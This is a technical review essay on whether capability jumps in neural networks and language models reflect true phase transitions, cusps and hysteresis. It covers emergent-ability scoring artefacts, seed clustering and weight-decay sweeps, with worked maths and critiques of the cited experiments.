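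Jones numerically located six cusps in the plane of temperature and steering strength (α). Near one of them, at a temperature of about 0.7015, two versions of a six-step loop are both stable for α between 0.072907 and 0.072992, a range about 0.1% wide. The range shrinks to zero at the cusp, where the temperature is about 0.7026.

These cusps also don't require the whole system to have a potential. A system that keeps repeating a cycle has none, because it cannot move downhill at every step. The cusp equation can still describe such a system near the cusp, because only one direction of change matters there and disturbances in the others die away.

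None of this is a capability jump. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the model neither gains nor loses a skill, and restarting the loop erases its history. Jones also found that slight steering switched the loop between chaotic and non-chaotic for 508 of 1,000 prompts, but the accuracy of ordinary arithmetic answers differed by only 0.36 percentage points (95% interval −0.36 to 1.08).

### The claimed transition near 7 billion parameters

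Sun and Haghighat (2025) make a more direct claim about scale in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*. They prompted six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with text from Wikipedia and had each generate 1,024 tokens at various temperatures. They then used the token vectors to calculate an "energy" that is lower when the tokens are more strongly related.

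Models of every size tested began to write nonsense at a temperature of about 1.2. Above that temperature, the energy fell again in the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but stayed high in those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Sun and Haghighat place a transition at about 7 billion parameters and interpret it as the point where models can recognise that they are writing nonsense.

Temperature is a control parameter in this experiment, since a user can raise or lower it without changing the model. Sun and Haghighat describe the transition at 1.2 as second-order, which would give no hysteresis. The number of parameters can't be varied this way, because the six models were trained separately. The experiment also doesn't directly test the claimed ability, for example by asking a model whether a passage makes sense.

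A change in model design could also explain the threshold. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the models up to 3 billion parameters use one table of vectors both to read tokens and to predict them, while those from 7 billion upwards use two separate tables. This change occurs exactly where the transition appears, and it involves the token vectors used to calculate the energy. Sun and Haghighat do not discuss this. They found the same threshold in versions of Qwen2.5 for mathematics and coding, but those versions build on the same designs. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with separate tables would be a better check.

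### Phase transitions far from equilibrium

According to Hong and Hong, Bahri and colleagues argue in a review that deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so "phase transition" is only a metaphor for a change in how training proceeds. This is a good reason to check equilibrium results such as the Maxwell rule before applying them to training. Farid also points out that the data and the learning rate change during training, so fewer classical theorems apply.

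But hysteresis does not require thermodynamic equilibrium, as the thermostat and superheated water show. Physicists also study phase transitions in systems that never reach equilibrium. Hong and Hong describe work by Miller, Zhang and Ganguli that applies a theory of such transitions to neural networks, in which training approaches a state where updates stop.

Farid labels each comparison between language models and dynamical systems as proved, measured or conjectured, which is more useful than accepting or rejecting the metaphor as a whole. Farid calls a sudden spike in the loss a bifurcation only if a parameter has been shown to cross a stability threshold. By these standards, the router's cusp is proved for a simplified model, while a cusp in ability as a function of scale is still a conjecture.

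## Check that the jump is real and that there are two states

Published scaling curves often show neither that a jump is real nor that there are two states. Many use a pass-or-fail score, which can make gradual progress look abrupt. Most plot only one training run at each size, which cannot reveal a second state.

### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a question takes 20 steps to answer, and the answer counts only if every step is right. If p is the chance of getting each step right and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p²⁰.

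| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of a correct 20-step answer | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

From the top row to the bottom one, accuracy on single steps rises by about a quarter, while accuracy on whole answers rises about seventyfold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to question the jumps that Wei and colleagues had collected. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, so the chance of getting a token right, exp(−loss), rises smoothly, but a score that requires many correct tokens jumps. They acknowledged that errors in real answers are not independent, but the resulting curves looked much like the published ones.

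Small tests make the problem worse. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 has a 56% chance of scoring zero on 50 such questions, and a score of zero would make its weak ability look absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers instead counted the tokens that would have to change to make each answer right, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

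They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent there appeared under two scores. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other was a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model rates the right option highest and 0 otherwise. For the LaMDA models, jumps in the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. The remaining abilities are not necessarily real jumps, because some of the other scores are also sharp.

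Schaeffer and colleagues did not conclude that all emergent abilities are illusions, and their method could miss a real jump. They screened BIG-Bench for emergence with a formula that divides the total rise in a score by the median step between successive models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula yields 8.5, below the cutoff for emergence, although the last step is 70 percentage points. The paper also lists some tasks, including modular arithmetic, as discontinuous whichever score is used.

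A jump that comes from how a task is scored can still matter. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 blog post, compares it to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can clear rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A cyberattack may fail if any one step is wrong, so a pass-or-fail score can be the right measure of danger. But this kind of jump gives no reason to expect hysteresis, because each model size has only one state.

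### Jumps that remain under a continuous score

Some abrupt changes do not depend on a pass-or-fail score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain value. A second-order transition would also produce such a sharp onset, so this is not evidence of two coexisting states.

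A smooth average can also hide jumps. If a model learns a thousand skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its average loss falls smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) split the average into the losses on individual examples and found many abrupt drops hidden in it. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against a jump in a particular ability. In the small Shakespeare model that Hong and Hong studied, several continuous measures, including word length and range of vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training, so the choice of one score is unlikely to explain the change.

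Averaging can create a jump as well. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It started to climb steeply when scores on easy questions stopped falling. Someone who saw only the overall score might take this for a transition between two states.

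The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth curves as a challenge to the idea that emergence is sudden. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the score, the prompt or the subset of questions changes, and looking for a mechanism inside the model. Changing the prompt matters because some apparent effects of model size come from the examples in the prompt.

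### Two clusters of training runs

A continuous score shows whether one run jumped, but an experimenter has to repeat the run with different seeds to find out whether there are two states. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to do addition, with problem lengths of up to 35 in training and a length of 40 in the test. They also trained 250 networks per size to count, with lengths of up to 30 in training and 60 in the test.

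At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer problems and one that mostly failed. The share of addition networks that scored above 20% rose gradually over most of the range of sizes, but the most common score jumped when successes began to outnumber failures. Accuracy plotted against size jumped suddenly for some seeds and was close to a straight line for others. Even a single seed's plot does not follow one network, because the seed produces unrelated starting weights at each size.

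Pass-or-fail scoring did not create the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by its largest per-token loss, which changes continuously as the network does, and the addition networks still formed two groups.

One change with size was truly abrupt. Addition networks with two layers always failed on longer problems, but some runs with three layers did very well. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a developer who trained one network per size would probably have put the threshold too high. A model can be large enough to acquire an ability even if most runs at its size fail to.

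Training hundreds of copies of a language model from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 of the smaller models scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already did so at 10%.

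The split also appeared in loss, not just accuracy. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the data lie from the closest distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001 for the 0.5-billion-parameter models at 10%. Loss also showed clusters among low-scoring models that were not visible in accuracy, while loss on the training text had a single smooth peak. For the larger model, the loss histograms use only 20 seeds per mix.

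A score near zero in this experiment means that the model failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer, not that it lacked the knowledge. The runs also shared most of their starting weights, so they may differ less than models trained from scratch would.

A third experiment looks more like a cusp. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, while a simpler rule moves the first one. The three-layer networks formed one cluster at around 70% accuracy. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. These two clusters lie on either side of the three-layer one, a pattern Zeeman called divergence. In a cusp model, depth would act as the splitting factor, though each point is again a separate network.

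### Random emergence within a run

A network that fails at the end of training may not have acquired the ability yet. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find when abilities appear in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model read the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and had to predict the next digit, 9.

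Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten seeds did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The models that learned it did so at widely different times, with larger models learning it earlier on average. The probability of the right digit, a continuous score, stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For most of the run the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a rise over several hundred steps would also look instantaneous.

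The cause was in the attention heads, which each weigh the earlier tokens differently. Baherwani and colleagues recorded the attention patterns in the first checkpoint that had the ability and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it, without changing that checkpoint's weights. Imposing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads restored most of the performance. Some of these heads attended to the previous token and others to the token to copy, and the task needed both kinds. The same approach worked for three other tasks, including one that requires identifying which of two people a sentence refers to.

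The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what the task required, even though it scored close to zero, so a low score does not show that a model is far from acquiring an ability.

Baherwani and colleagues reproduced the effect with an artificial task in which each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped whenever the network found the right inputs for another output bit. When they biased the attention heads towards the right inputs from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once, so the abruptness came from the difficulty of finding those inputs.

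A long wait followed by a jump at a random time would fit noise-driven escape from a metastable state. But the seeds also gave the networks different starting weights, which could explain the different times instead. The Pythia models kept the ability once they had it, but their training continued in the same way, and nobody tried to reverse it.

### The chance of missing an ability

If 20% of training runs at a given size acquire an ability, a single run will miss it 80% of the time. The ability will appear at least once in ten independent runs with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and it takes 14 runs to reach 95%. If only 5% of runs acquire the ability, it would appear in a set of ten only 40% of the time. Even if all ten runs fail, the success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

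The same arithmetic shows how gradual change can look like a jump. Suppose the success rates at four increasing sizes are 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%. If many developers each trained one model per size, 83% of them would see a single jump from failure to success. The jump would come at the second size for 11% of all developers, at the third for 43% and at the fourth for 29%.

The largest training runs are expensive, so developers rarely repeat them. A test that finds no dangerous ability in one finished model is still evidence about that model, but it is much weaker evidence about the next model trained with the same recipe.

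### The catastrophe flags

The physicist Robert Gilmore extended Zeeman's list of signs of a cusp to eight and called them catastrophe flags. Han van der Maas explains them in the textbook *Complex systems research in Psychology*. Most of the flags have a counterpart in neural networks.

| Flag | Meaning | Possible test on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Two modes | Results cluster around two values | Train many seeds at one setting and plot a continuous score |
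| Inaccessible middle | Values between the clusters are unstable | Hold the settings fixed at a middling score and keep training |
| Sudden jump | A small change in conditions moves the state a long way | Change a control parameter in small steps |
| Hysteresis | The jumps up and down happen at different settings | Run a two-way sweep |
| Divergence | One cluster splits into two as the splitting factor rises | Repeat the seed test at several values of a second control parameter |
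| Slow recovery | The state returns more slowly after a disturbance | Disturb the weights slightly and time the return |
| High variance | Random fluctuations grow near a fold | Compare the spread of scores across successive checkpoints |
| Large response | A small push has a bigger effect near a fold | Apply the same small change at several settings |

Van der Maas suggests starting with the two modes, because testing for them doesn't require sweeping the control parameter. He treats them as necessary but not sufficient, since a population can also have two clusters because its members pass quickly through the middle, so that few are there at any moment. He also notes that a graph over time cannot distinguish a jump from rapid but continuous growth. If the experimenter freezes the control parameter halfway, the state stays where it is under continuous growth but keeps moving to one side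 or the other in a true jump.

One experiment tested directly whether people would perform at an intermediate level. They had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words, and earned the most for being right 75% of the time. They switched between fast guessing, at about 50%, and slower, accurate answers rather than settling into a steady 75%. An average score can therefore be intermediate even if no individual state is, and the same applies to the mean over many seeds.

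Slow recovery and high variance occur because the valley flattens as it approaches a fold. In the cusp model with b = 3, the second derivative in the low valley is 6 at a = 0 but only about 1.16 at a = 1.9, just before the fold at a = 2. A small disturbance then takes about five times as long to die away, and if the noise is weak, the variance is about five times as large. These flags could warn of a jump, though van der Maas finds it hard to avoid both false alarms and missed transitions.

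### Cusp regression

An experimenter can also fit the cusp equation to data. The statistician Loren Cobb added random noise to the model, which turns the potential into a probability distribution:

probability density of x ∝ exp((ax + bx²/2 − x⁴/4) / D)

Here D is the strength of the noise, and the peaks of the distribution lie at the bottoms of the valleys. The method estimates a and b indirectly. It treats each as a weighted sum of measured quantities, such as a model's size and the share of code in its training data, and finds the weights that make the observed results most probable.

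Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers, in *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R*, provide software for this and describe Cobb's three conditions for accepting a cusp. It must fit clearly better than a straight line, the relevant weights must differ significantly from zero, and at least 10% of the cases must lie in the region with two stable states. The 10% figure is somewhat arbitrary, so they also recommend a stricter comparison with a logistic curve:

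x = 1 / (1 + exp(−a/b²))

This curve can be as steep as needed to fit the data, but it has only one value of x for each pair of a and b. If it fits as well as the cusp, the data are not evidence for two states. The comparison uses the AIC and the BIC, which measure a model's fit and penalise extra parameters; lower values are better.

Their main example uses 1,387 Dutch people's opinions on whether companies should have to share profits with workers. Political orientation was the main influence on a, and political involvement determined b. The cusp had by far the best BIC, at 3,660 compared with 3,986 for the logistic curve and 4,019 for a straight line. But it had the lowest explained variance, the more familiar measure, at −0.10 compared with 0.16 for the logistic curve. Grasman and colleagues advise against relying on explained variance for a cusp, because it can be negative even for a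 good model.

The rating scales also produced extra peaks, because people could choose only whole numbers. A benchmark with few questions could produce extra peaks in the scores of a set of neural networks, which is another reason to use a continuous score.

Cobb's method requires independent data points, so it can't be used on successive checkpoints from one run. Runs with separate seeds are independent, and the 80 Qwen2.5 runs per mix would be suitable. Eighty might be enough, since the cusp had a lower BIC than the logistic curve (117 against 127) when Grasman and colleagues fitted both to just 50 artificial cases generated from a cusp. However, the formula describes systems that have had time to cross between the valleys, and most training runs probably end too soon for that.

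Showing that a cusp fits better than a logistic curve only rules out a single steep response. Suppose each run ends in one of two fixed clusters, and the chance of ending in the better one rises smoothly with size. The cusp would probably still fit better, even if no network could ever move between the clusters. A fair comparison would therefore include a model with two clusters and no folds.

### What two clusters leave open

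Two clusters of scores show that the same settings can lead to two different results. If the score is continuous and there are enough seeds, this is good evidence against a curve with only one outcome at each size. Bistability could explain the clusters, but so could other things.

Some runs may be unfinished. Suppose that every network eventually acquires an ability, after a random wait that averages 100,000 steps. If training stops at 143,000 steps, as it does for Pythia, about 24% of the networks will still lack the ability. Twice as much training would reduce that to 6%, so the failing cluster would be temporary rather than a stable state. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition networks only until they had mastered the shorter problems, or for 30,000 steps at most. Grokking shows that success on new problems can come much later.

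The seed may also determine early in training which rule a network learns. In the experiment with unicorns, every training question was consistent with both rules, so a network that had learned the simpler rule made no errors that could correct it. The lack of errors, rather than a ridge, may explain why it kept that rule. In that case the outcome depends on history, but there may be no fold at which the network would switch rules.

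A two-way sweep can separate these explanations if it starts with networks from both clusters. Under hysteresis, the failing networks gain the ability at one setting and the successful ones lose it only at a lower setting. If the clusters merge at every setting once the networks have trained long enough, the failing runs were unfinished. If no network changes cluster anywhere in the range, each network's cluster was set early in training, and changing the control parameter does not reverse it.

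## Sweep weight decay up and down

The strength of weight decay is the training setting most like a magnet's external field, because a researcher can slowly raise and lower it on one network without changing the data or the architecture. Weight decay adds a bowl-shaped term to the potential, centred on the point where all the weights are zero, and a higher setting makes the bowl steeper. Without weight decay, training fits the data as closely as it can, while enough weight decay shrinks all the weights to zero, so the network gives the same output for every input.

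Physicists who study these sweeps usually write β for the strength of weight decay, η for the strength of a feature (a pattern that links inputs to outputs), and λ for how strongly the network uses that feature. In the earlier formula for gradient descent, λ stood for weight decay and η for the step size, or learning rate.

### Depth and the order of the transition

As β rises, a network may lose a feature gradually or suddenly, depending on the network's depth. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved this for linear networks, in which each layer only computes weighted sums of its inputs. They define the depth D as the number of hidden layers between the input and the output. Other papers count the layers of weights instead, which gives a number one higher.

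| Hidden layers (D) | Layers of weights | Transition as β changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 2 | Second-order |
| 2 or more | 3 or more | First-order |

A simplified version of their argument gives every layer the same weight b. Apart from a constant, the loss is then

loss = Pb^(2D+2) − Qb^(D+1) + Rβb²

where P, Q and R are positive numbers that depend on the data and the network. The middle term rewards learning and the last one penalises it. With D = 1, both are proportional to b². As β falls past the point where they balance, b grows smoothly from zero, as in Landau's theory of second-order transitions. With D = 2, the reward is proportional to b³, which is much smaller than b² when b is close to zero. A network with tiny weights then gains nothing by enlarging them slightly, however weak the weight decay, so b = 0 is always the bottom of a valley.

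The theorem concerns the lowest loss any weights can reach, so, like the Maxwell rule, it may not locate the point where a real network jumps. Ziyin and Ueda trained networks with two hidden layers, starting from either large or small random weights. Over a wide range of β, the two groups ended in different states, which is direct evidence of bistability.

Networks with tanh units, whose response bends smoothly, showed the same two orders of transition. The theory may not apply to ReLU units, a common type whose response has a sharp corner at zero. The theory also depends on a penalty that uses the square of the weights. When Ziyin and Ueda used the power D + 2 instead, the valley at zero disappeared, although training still took a long time to leave that point.

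### A worked example with three layers

Take a linear network with three layers of weights and one feature of strength η = 0.8, so that the best prediction of the output is 0.8 times the input. The network multiplies the input by three weights in turn, and λ is their product. Weight decay evens out the layers over time, so each weight settles at λ^(1/3). The loss, apart from a constant, is

V = (λ − η)²/2 + (3β/2)λ^(2/3)

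The first term is the error and the second is the cost of the three weights. Away from λ = 0, the network can rest only where the slope is zero:

λ − η + βλ^(−1/3) = 0

This rearranges to β = (η − λ)λ^(1/3). As λ goes from 0 to 0.8, the right-hand side rises from zero to a peak of 0.6 × 0.2^(1/3), or about 0.351, at λ = η/4 = 0.2, then falls back to zero. For any β below this peak there are two solutions. The larger is the learned state and the smaller is the ridge. They merge at β ≈ 0.351, and above that value the learned state no longer exists.

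The two states have equal loss at a lower β. At any solution of the equation, the loss exceeds that of the unlearned state by λ(η/2 − λ), which is zero at λ = 0.4, where β = 0.4^(4/3), or about 0.295. The learned state is metastable for β between 0.295 and 0.351.

The unlearned state, λ = 0, is stable at every positive β. Near zero, V changes by (3β/2)w² − ηw³, where w is the weight in each layer. The squared term is larger when w is small enough, so V increases.

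| β | λ as β rises from 0 | λ as β falls from above 0.351 | State with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 | Learned |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0 | Learned |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0 | Unlearned |
| 0.32 | 0.34 | 0 | Unlearned |
| 0.35 | 0.22 | 0 | Unlearned |
| 0.36 | 0 | 0 | Unlearned |

Without noise, the loss of the feature is therefore permanent at any positive β. This is extreme hysteresis, but the system has only one fold, so it is not a cusp, which has a fold at each end of the loop. It resembles the irreversible switch in living cells, except that the lasting state is the one without the feature. A developer who used strong weight decay to remove a feature from such a network could safely lower β afterwards.

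With weight decay turned off completely (β = 0), however, a network with small weights left over can learn the feature again. It learns slowly because the loss is almost flat around λ = 0. If each weight starts at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.01, relearning takes about 125,000 steps, so a short test would miss it.

### Several features and more layers

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, solved the same problem for any number of features and layers. With n layers of weights, where n is at least 3, and inputs scaled to have equal variance, their formulas are

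β at the fold = η^(2−2/n) × n(n−2)^(1−2/n) / (2n−2)^(2−2/n)

β at equal loss = η^(2−2/n) × (n−2)^(1−2/n) / (n−1)^(2−2/n)

For n = 3 and η = 0.8, these give the same fold at 0.351 and equal loss at 0.295. A stronger feature, with η = 0.9, has its fold at 0.411 and equal loss at 0.345. As β rises, the network loses its features in order from weakest to strongest. A state with the weaker feature but not the stronger one is unstable, so weight decay cannot remove a strong feature from this network while leaving the weaker ones in place. That would be a serious limitation if the dangerous ability were among the strongest.

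Depth widens the range over which a network keeps a feature even though the loss would be lower without it. With ten layers and η = 0.8, the fold is at about 0.194 and the equal-loss point is at 0.068, so the learned state is metastable over about 65% of the range below the fold, compared with 16% for three layers.

These formulas assume unlimited data, no noise, and inputs whose correlations line up with the features. When Ladewig and colleagues dropped the last assumption in numerical tests, they found the same kind of transitions. With small samples, the transition came at a slightly different β in each sample, which blurred its average position. In their training experiments, they only raised β from zero, so they tested only the upward half of the loop.

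### Carried-over and fresh networks

In the three-layer example, whether a new network learns the feature depends on which side of the ridge it starts on. The ridge is where each weight is about 0.13 when β = 0.1, and about 0.45 when β = 0.32. A network whose weights all start at 0.3 would therefore learn the feature at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.32. A network that had already learned the feature would keep it at both values.

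Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, found this pattern in networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid (smooth, S-shaped) units. They trained the networks to predict one number from two others that were closely correlated with it. In one series they raised β in steps, starting each round of training from the previous round's weights, and in another they trained a new network at every β. The new networks began to fail at a lower β than the carried-over ones, and near the transition only some of the new networks learned the task.

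This comparison is good evidence of path dependence because networks with the same β and data ended up in different states. But the experiment only increased β, so it did not trace a full hysteresis loop. The carried-over networks had also trained for longer in total. Training a few fresh networks for equally long would show whether that matters. The paper's abstract swaps the two orders of transition, but its main text agrees with Ziyin and Ueda.

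### Escape from a trapped state

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) tests whether the noise of gradient descent can restore a lost feature. The linear network had 170 weights in three layers, and two features with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. It trained on 512 examples in random batches of 64, so an epoch, or one pass through the data, took eight steps.

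They first trained a network at β = 0.361, just above the setting where the weaker feature disappeared in their sweep. They then did the downward half of a sweep in one step, lowering β to 0.32, and waited. They repeated each experiment with 50 seeds.

| Starting point | Time to learn both features at β = 0.32 |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 epochs |
| Stronger feature only | About 5,500 epochs |
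| Neither feature | More than 10,000 epochs |

The network that started with neither feature learned one after more than 7,000 epochs, then stayed at one feature for a long time before it learned the other. Both changes were abrupt.

Ersoy and Wiesner explain these delays with the formula for escape over a ridge. They take the strength of the noise to be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, which gives

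log(wait) = constant + k × (batch size / learning rate)

where k depends on the height of the ridge. If this is right, the wait is extremely sensitive to ordinary training settings. Suppose the ridge multiplies the wait by 100 at one batch size. Doubling the batch size would raise that factor to 10,000.

They measured the wait at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, and a straight line fitted the results with R² = 0.991. The test is weaker than that figure suggests, because a lower learning rate slows all training, and a wait proportional to 1 divided by the learning rate would give R² ≈ 0.91 at the same five points. They kept the batch size at 64 throughout, so its predicted effect remains untested.

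Another problem is that the slope of the line implies a ridge height of about 0.15, while Ersoy and Wiesner calculate 0.003 for the easiest path. They attribute the gap to the shape of the landscape in the other 169 directions, but in the standard formula those directions change the constant, not the slope.

Ersoy and Wiesner propose the same mechanism for grokking. To imitate grokking more closely, they trained a network that had only the stronger feature, using 25 examples and β = 0.0025. Its error on new examples stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped sharply. But the stated batch size was again 64, which is larger than the training set. Unless the program sampled with replacement, every step used all the data, so no sampling noise could drive an escape.

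In all the delayed runs, the experimenters had deliberately put the network into the trapped state. The network that started from random weights learned both features almost at once. The experiment therefore shows that a trapped network can produce a grokking-like delay, but not that ordinary training leads to such a trap.

### A discrepancy in the trapping experiment

Ersoy and Wiesner describe the escape at β = 0.32 as a move to the state with the lowest loss. The formulas for the three-layer network give the opposite result. For the weaker feature, the learned state is at λ ≈ 0.34 and the ridge at λ ≈ 0.09. The paper puts the ridge at 0.41, but that value does not solve the paper's own equation.

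This feature contributes 0.320 to the loss in the unlearned state, 0.348 on the ridge and 0.340 in the learned state. To reach the learned state, the network would have had to climb 0.028 and end up with a higher loss, and a climb of only 0.009 would take it back. Noise could move the network into the learned state, but it should take much less time to move it back.

The formulas that Ladewig and colleagues published two months later support this reading. A β of 0.32 is below the stronger feature's equal-loss point (0.345) and above the weaker feature's (0.295), so the best state has the stronger feature alone. The trapped network started in that state.

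A missing factor of 3 may explain the error. The loss function printed in the 2026 paper has β/2 where the equilibrium condition requires 3β/2. With β/2, the learned state would indeed be better at 0.32, but the fold would be at about 1.05. In the experiment, the weaker feature disappeared at about 0.36, close to the predicted 0.351.

Alternatively, β may not have been 0.32. The caption of the delay graph gives 0.03, although the main text and the appendix both give 0.32. At 0.03 the learned state would be much better, as the explanation requires, but the ridge would be only about 0.00002 high. The paper also describes its sweep once as raising β and once as lowering it. The jumps fit a rising sweep, because they lie near the folds where learned states disappear.

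The long delays may well be real, but their cause is uncertain. Someone could settle this by repeating the run with β confirmed, recording λ for the weaker feature, and continuing long enough to see whether the network falls back.

### Jumps in one direction only

In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2023) proved that random sampling during training can lower a linear network's rank (the number of independent features it uses), but the probability of moving back to the higher rank is zero. The proof applies to networks with at least three layers of weights when weight decay and the learning rate are small enough. This result conflicts with noise-driven recovery.

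A lost feature stays lost because the layers multiply one another. In a three-layer network, an example pulls on each weight in proportion to the product of the other two. If all three weights are 0.01 and η = 0.8, the data pull each weight up with a strength of about 0.00008, while weight decay with β = 0.1 pulls it down with a strength of 0.001. Even an example that pulled ten times as hard as usual would not overcome the decay. The noise also shrinks with the weights, so it does not bring the feature back.

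The escape formula that Ersoy and Wiesner use does not include this effect. It assumes the noise is equally strong everywhere, an approximation that Wang and Jacot reject for these networks. The 2026 paper lists Wang and Jacot's work in its references but does not discuss the conflict.

Wang and Jacot prove their theorem under different assumptions. It covers filling in missing entries of a table, and it assumes that each step draws a known entry at random, with repetition allowed. Most training programs instead shuffle the data and use every example once per epoch. A β of 0.32 and a learning rate of 0.08 may also be too large for the theorem, since a large enough step could move a weight across the ridge.

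Because of these differences, the two papers do not strictly contradict each other. But Wang and Jacot expect their no-return claim to hold for other tasks too, and their reasoning does not depend on how the program draws examples. Stronger weight decay only adds to the downward pull. Their account is the more convincing one for ordinary sampling noise.

A sweep with random numbers added directly to the training updates can also show a feature returning when a sweep with ordinary sampling noise would not, because the added noise does not fade as the weights shrink. When Ziyin and Ueda added such noise, their networks with two hidden layers escaped from near zero. The loss rose slightly before it fell, as expected when a network crosses a ridge.

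Wang and Jacot also demonstrated a downward jump in practice. They gave a three-layer network three entries of a two-by-two table and had it fill in the fourth. The simplest solution has rank 1, but networks usually settle at rank 2 and get the fourth entry wrong. With β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, one network dropped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps.

At several points in this run, they copied the network and continued training the copies with β = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.02. Copies made before the drop got the missing entry wrong, while those made after it got it right. All the copies finished under the same settings, so their different results clearly show path dependence. Losing a feature improved the result here because the extra feature had let the network fit the known entries without finding the pattern behind them.

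Such jumps can take an extremely long time. The proof relies on a chance run of draws that all come from the same part of the table. For rank 1 in a two-by-two table, it guarantees a probability of only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for a run of 100 such draws. The true probability of a jump may be much higher, but Wang and Jacot say that the average wait can be absurdly large. In their tests on a harder version of the table, five networks with four layers all jumped within 5,000 steps, while five with three layers did not.

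### Handwritten digits

The networks described so far learned artificial patterns. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025) swept β on networks that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 sigmoid units. Starting from β = 0, they trained the network, raised β slightly, and trained it again from the weights it had just learned.

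The network lost its ability in steps. Ersoy and colleagues marked five main transitions, and at each one the network stopped recognising one or more of the digits. The average loss, a continuous score, jumped at the same points, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create the transitions. Three networks with different initial weights followed almost identical curves, so chance differences between seeds are an unlikely explanation. Raising the learning rate tenfold did not move the transitions.

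This is the closest these experiments come to a capability jump, because people can directly test whether a network recognises a digit. However, the sweep only raised β, so it doesn't show whether lowering β again would bring the digits back at the same settings, bring them back only at lower settings, or leave them lost. The theory for linear networks predicts that they would stay lost, at least without noise.

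Training at each setting also stopped after five epochs without improvement. That may be too short to tell a stable state from a metastable one, because the linear networks stayed trapped for thousands of epochs. Repeating the sweep with much longer training at a few settings near each transition would show whether the jumps move towards the point of equal loss.

The linear theory describes only part of this sweep. Ladewig and colleagues re-examined the digit networks and found that, at high β, the number of features in use changed in distinct jumps and was similar in every layer. Below β ≈ 0.02, the layers differed more and the strengths of individual features no longer showed sudden onsets. The theory therefore works better where weight decay has removed much of what the network could do than where the network performs well.

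### Large language models

These results show that hysteresis can occur in neural networks, but not that it does in large language models. Ersoy and colleagues tested only feed-forward networks, in which each layer passes its output straight to the next. They expect similar transitions in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but call this an open question.

Transformers may not show hysteresis. The valley at zero exists because a feature has to pass through at least three layers of weights, all close to zero in the unlearned state. But transformers have connections that carry information around each layer, so a feature may not need every layer. If it needs only two, the linear theory predicts a second-order transition with no hysteresis.

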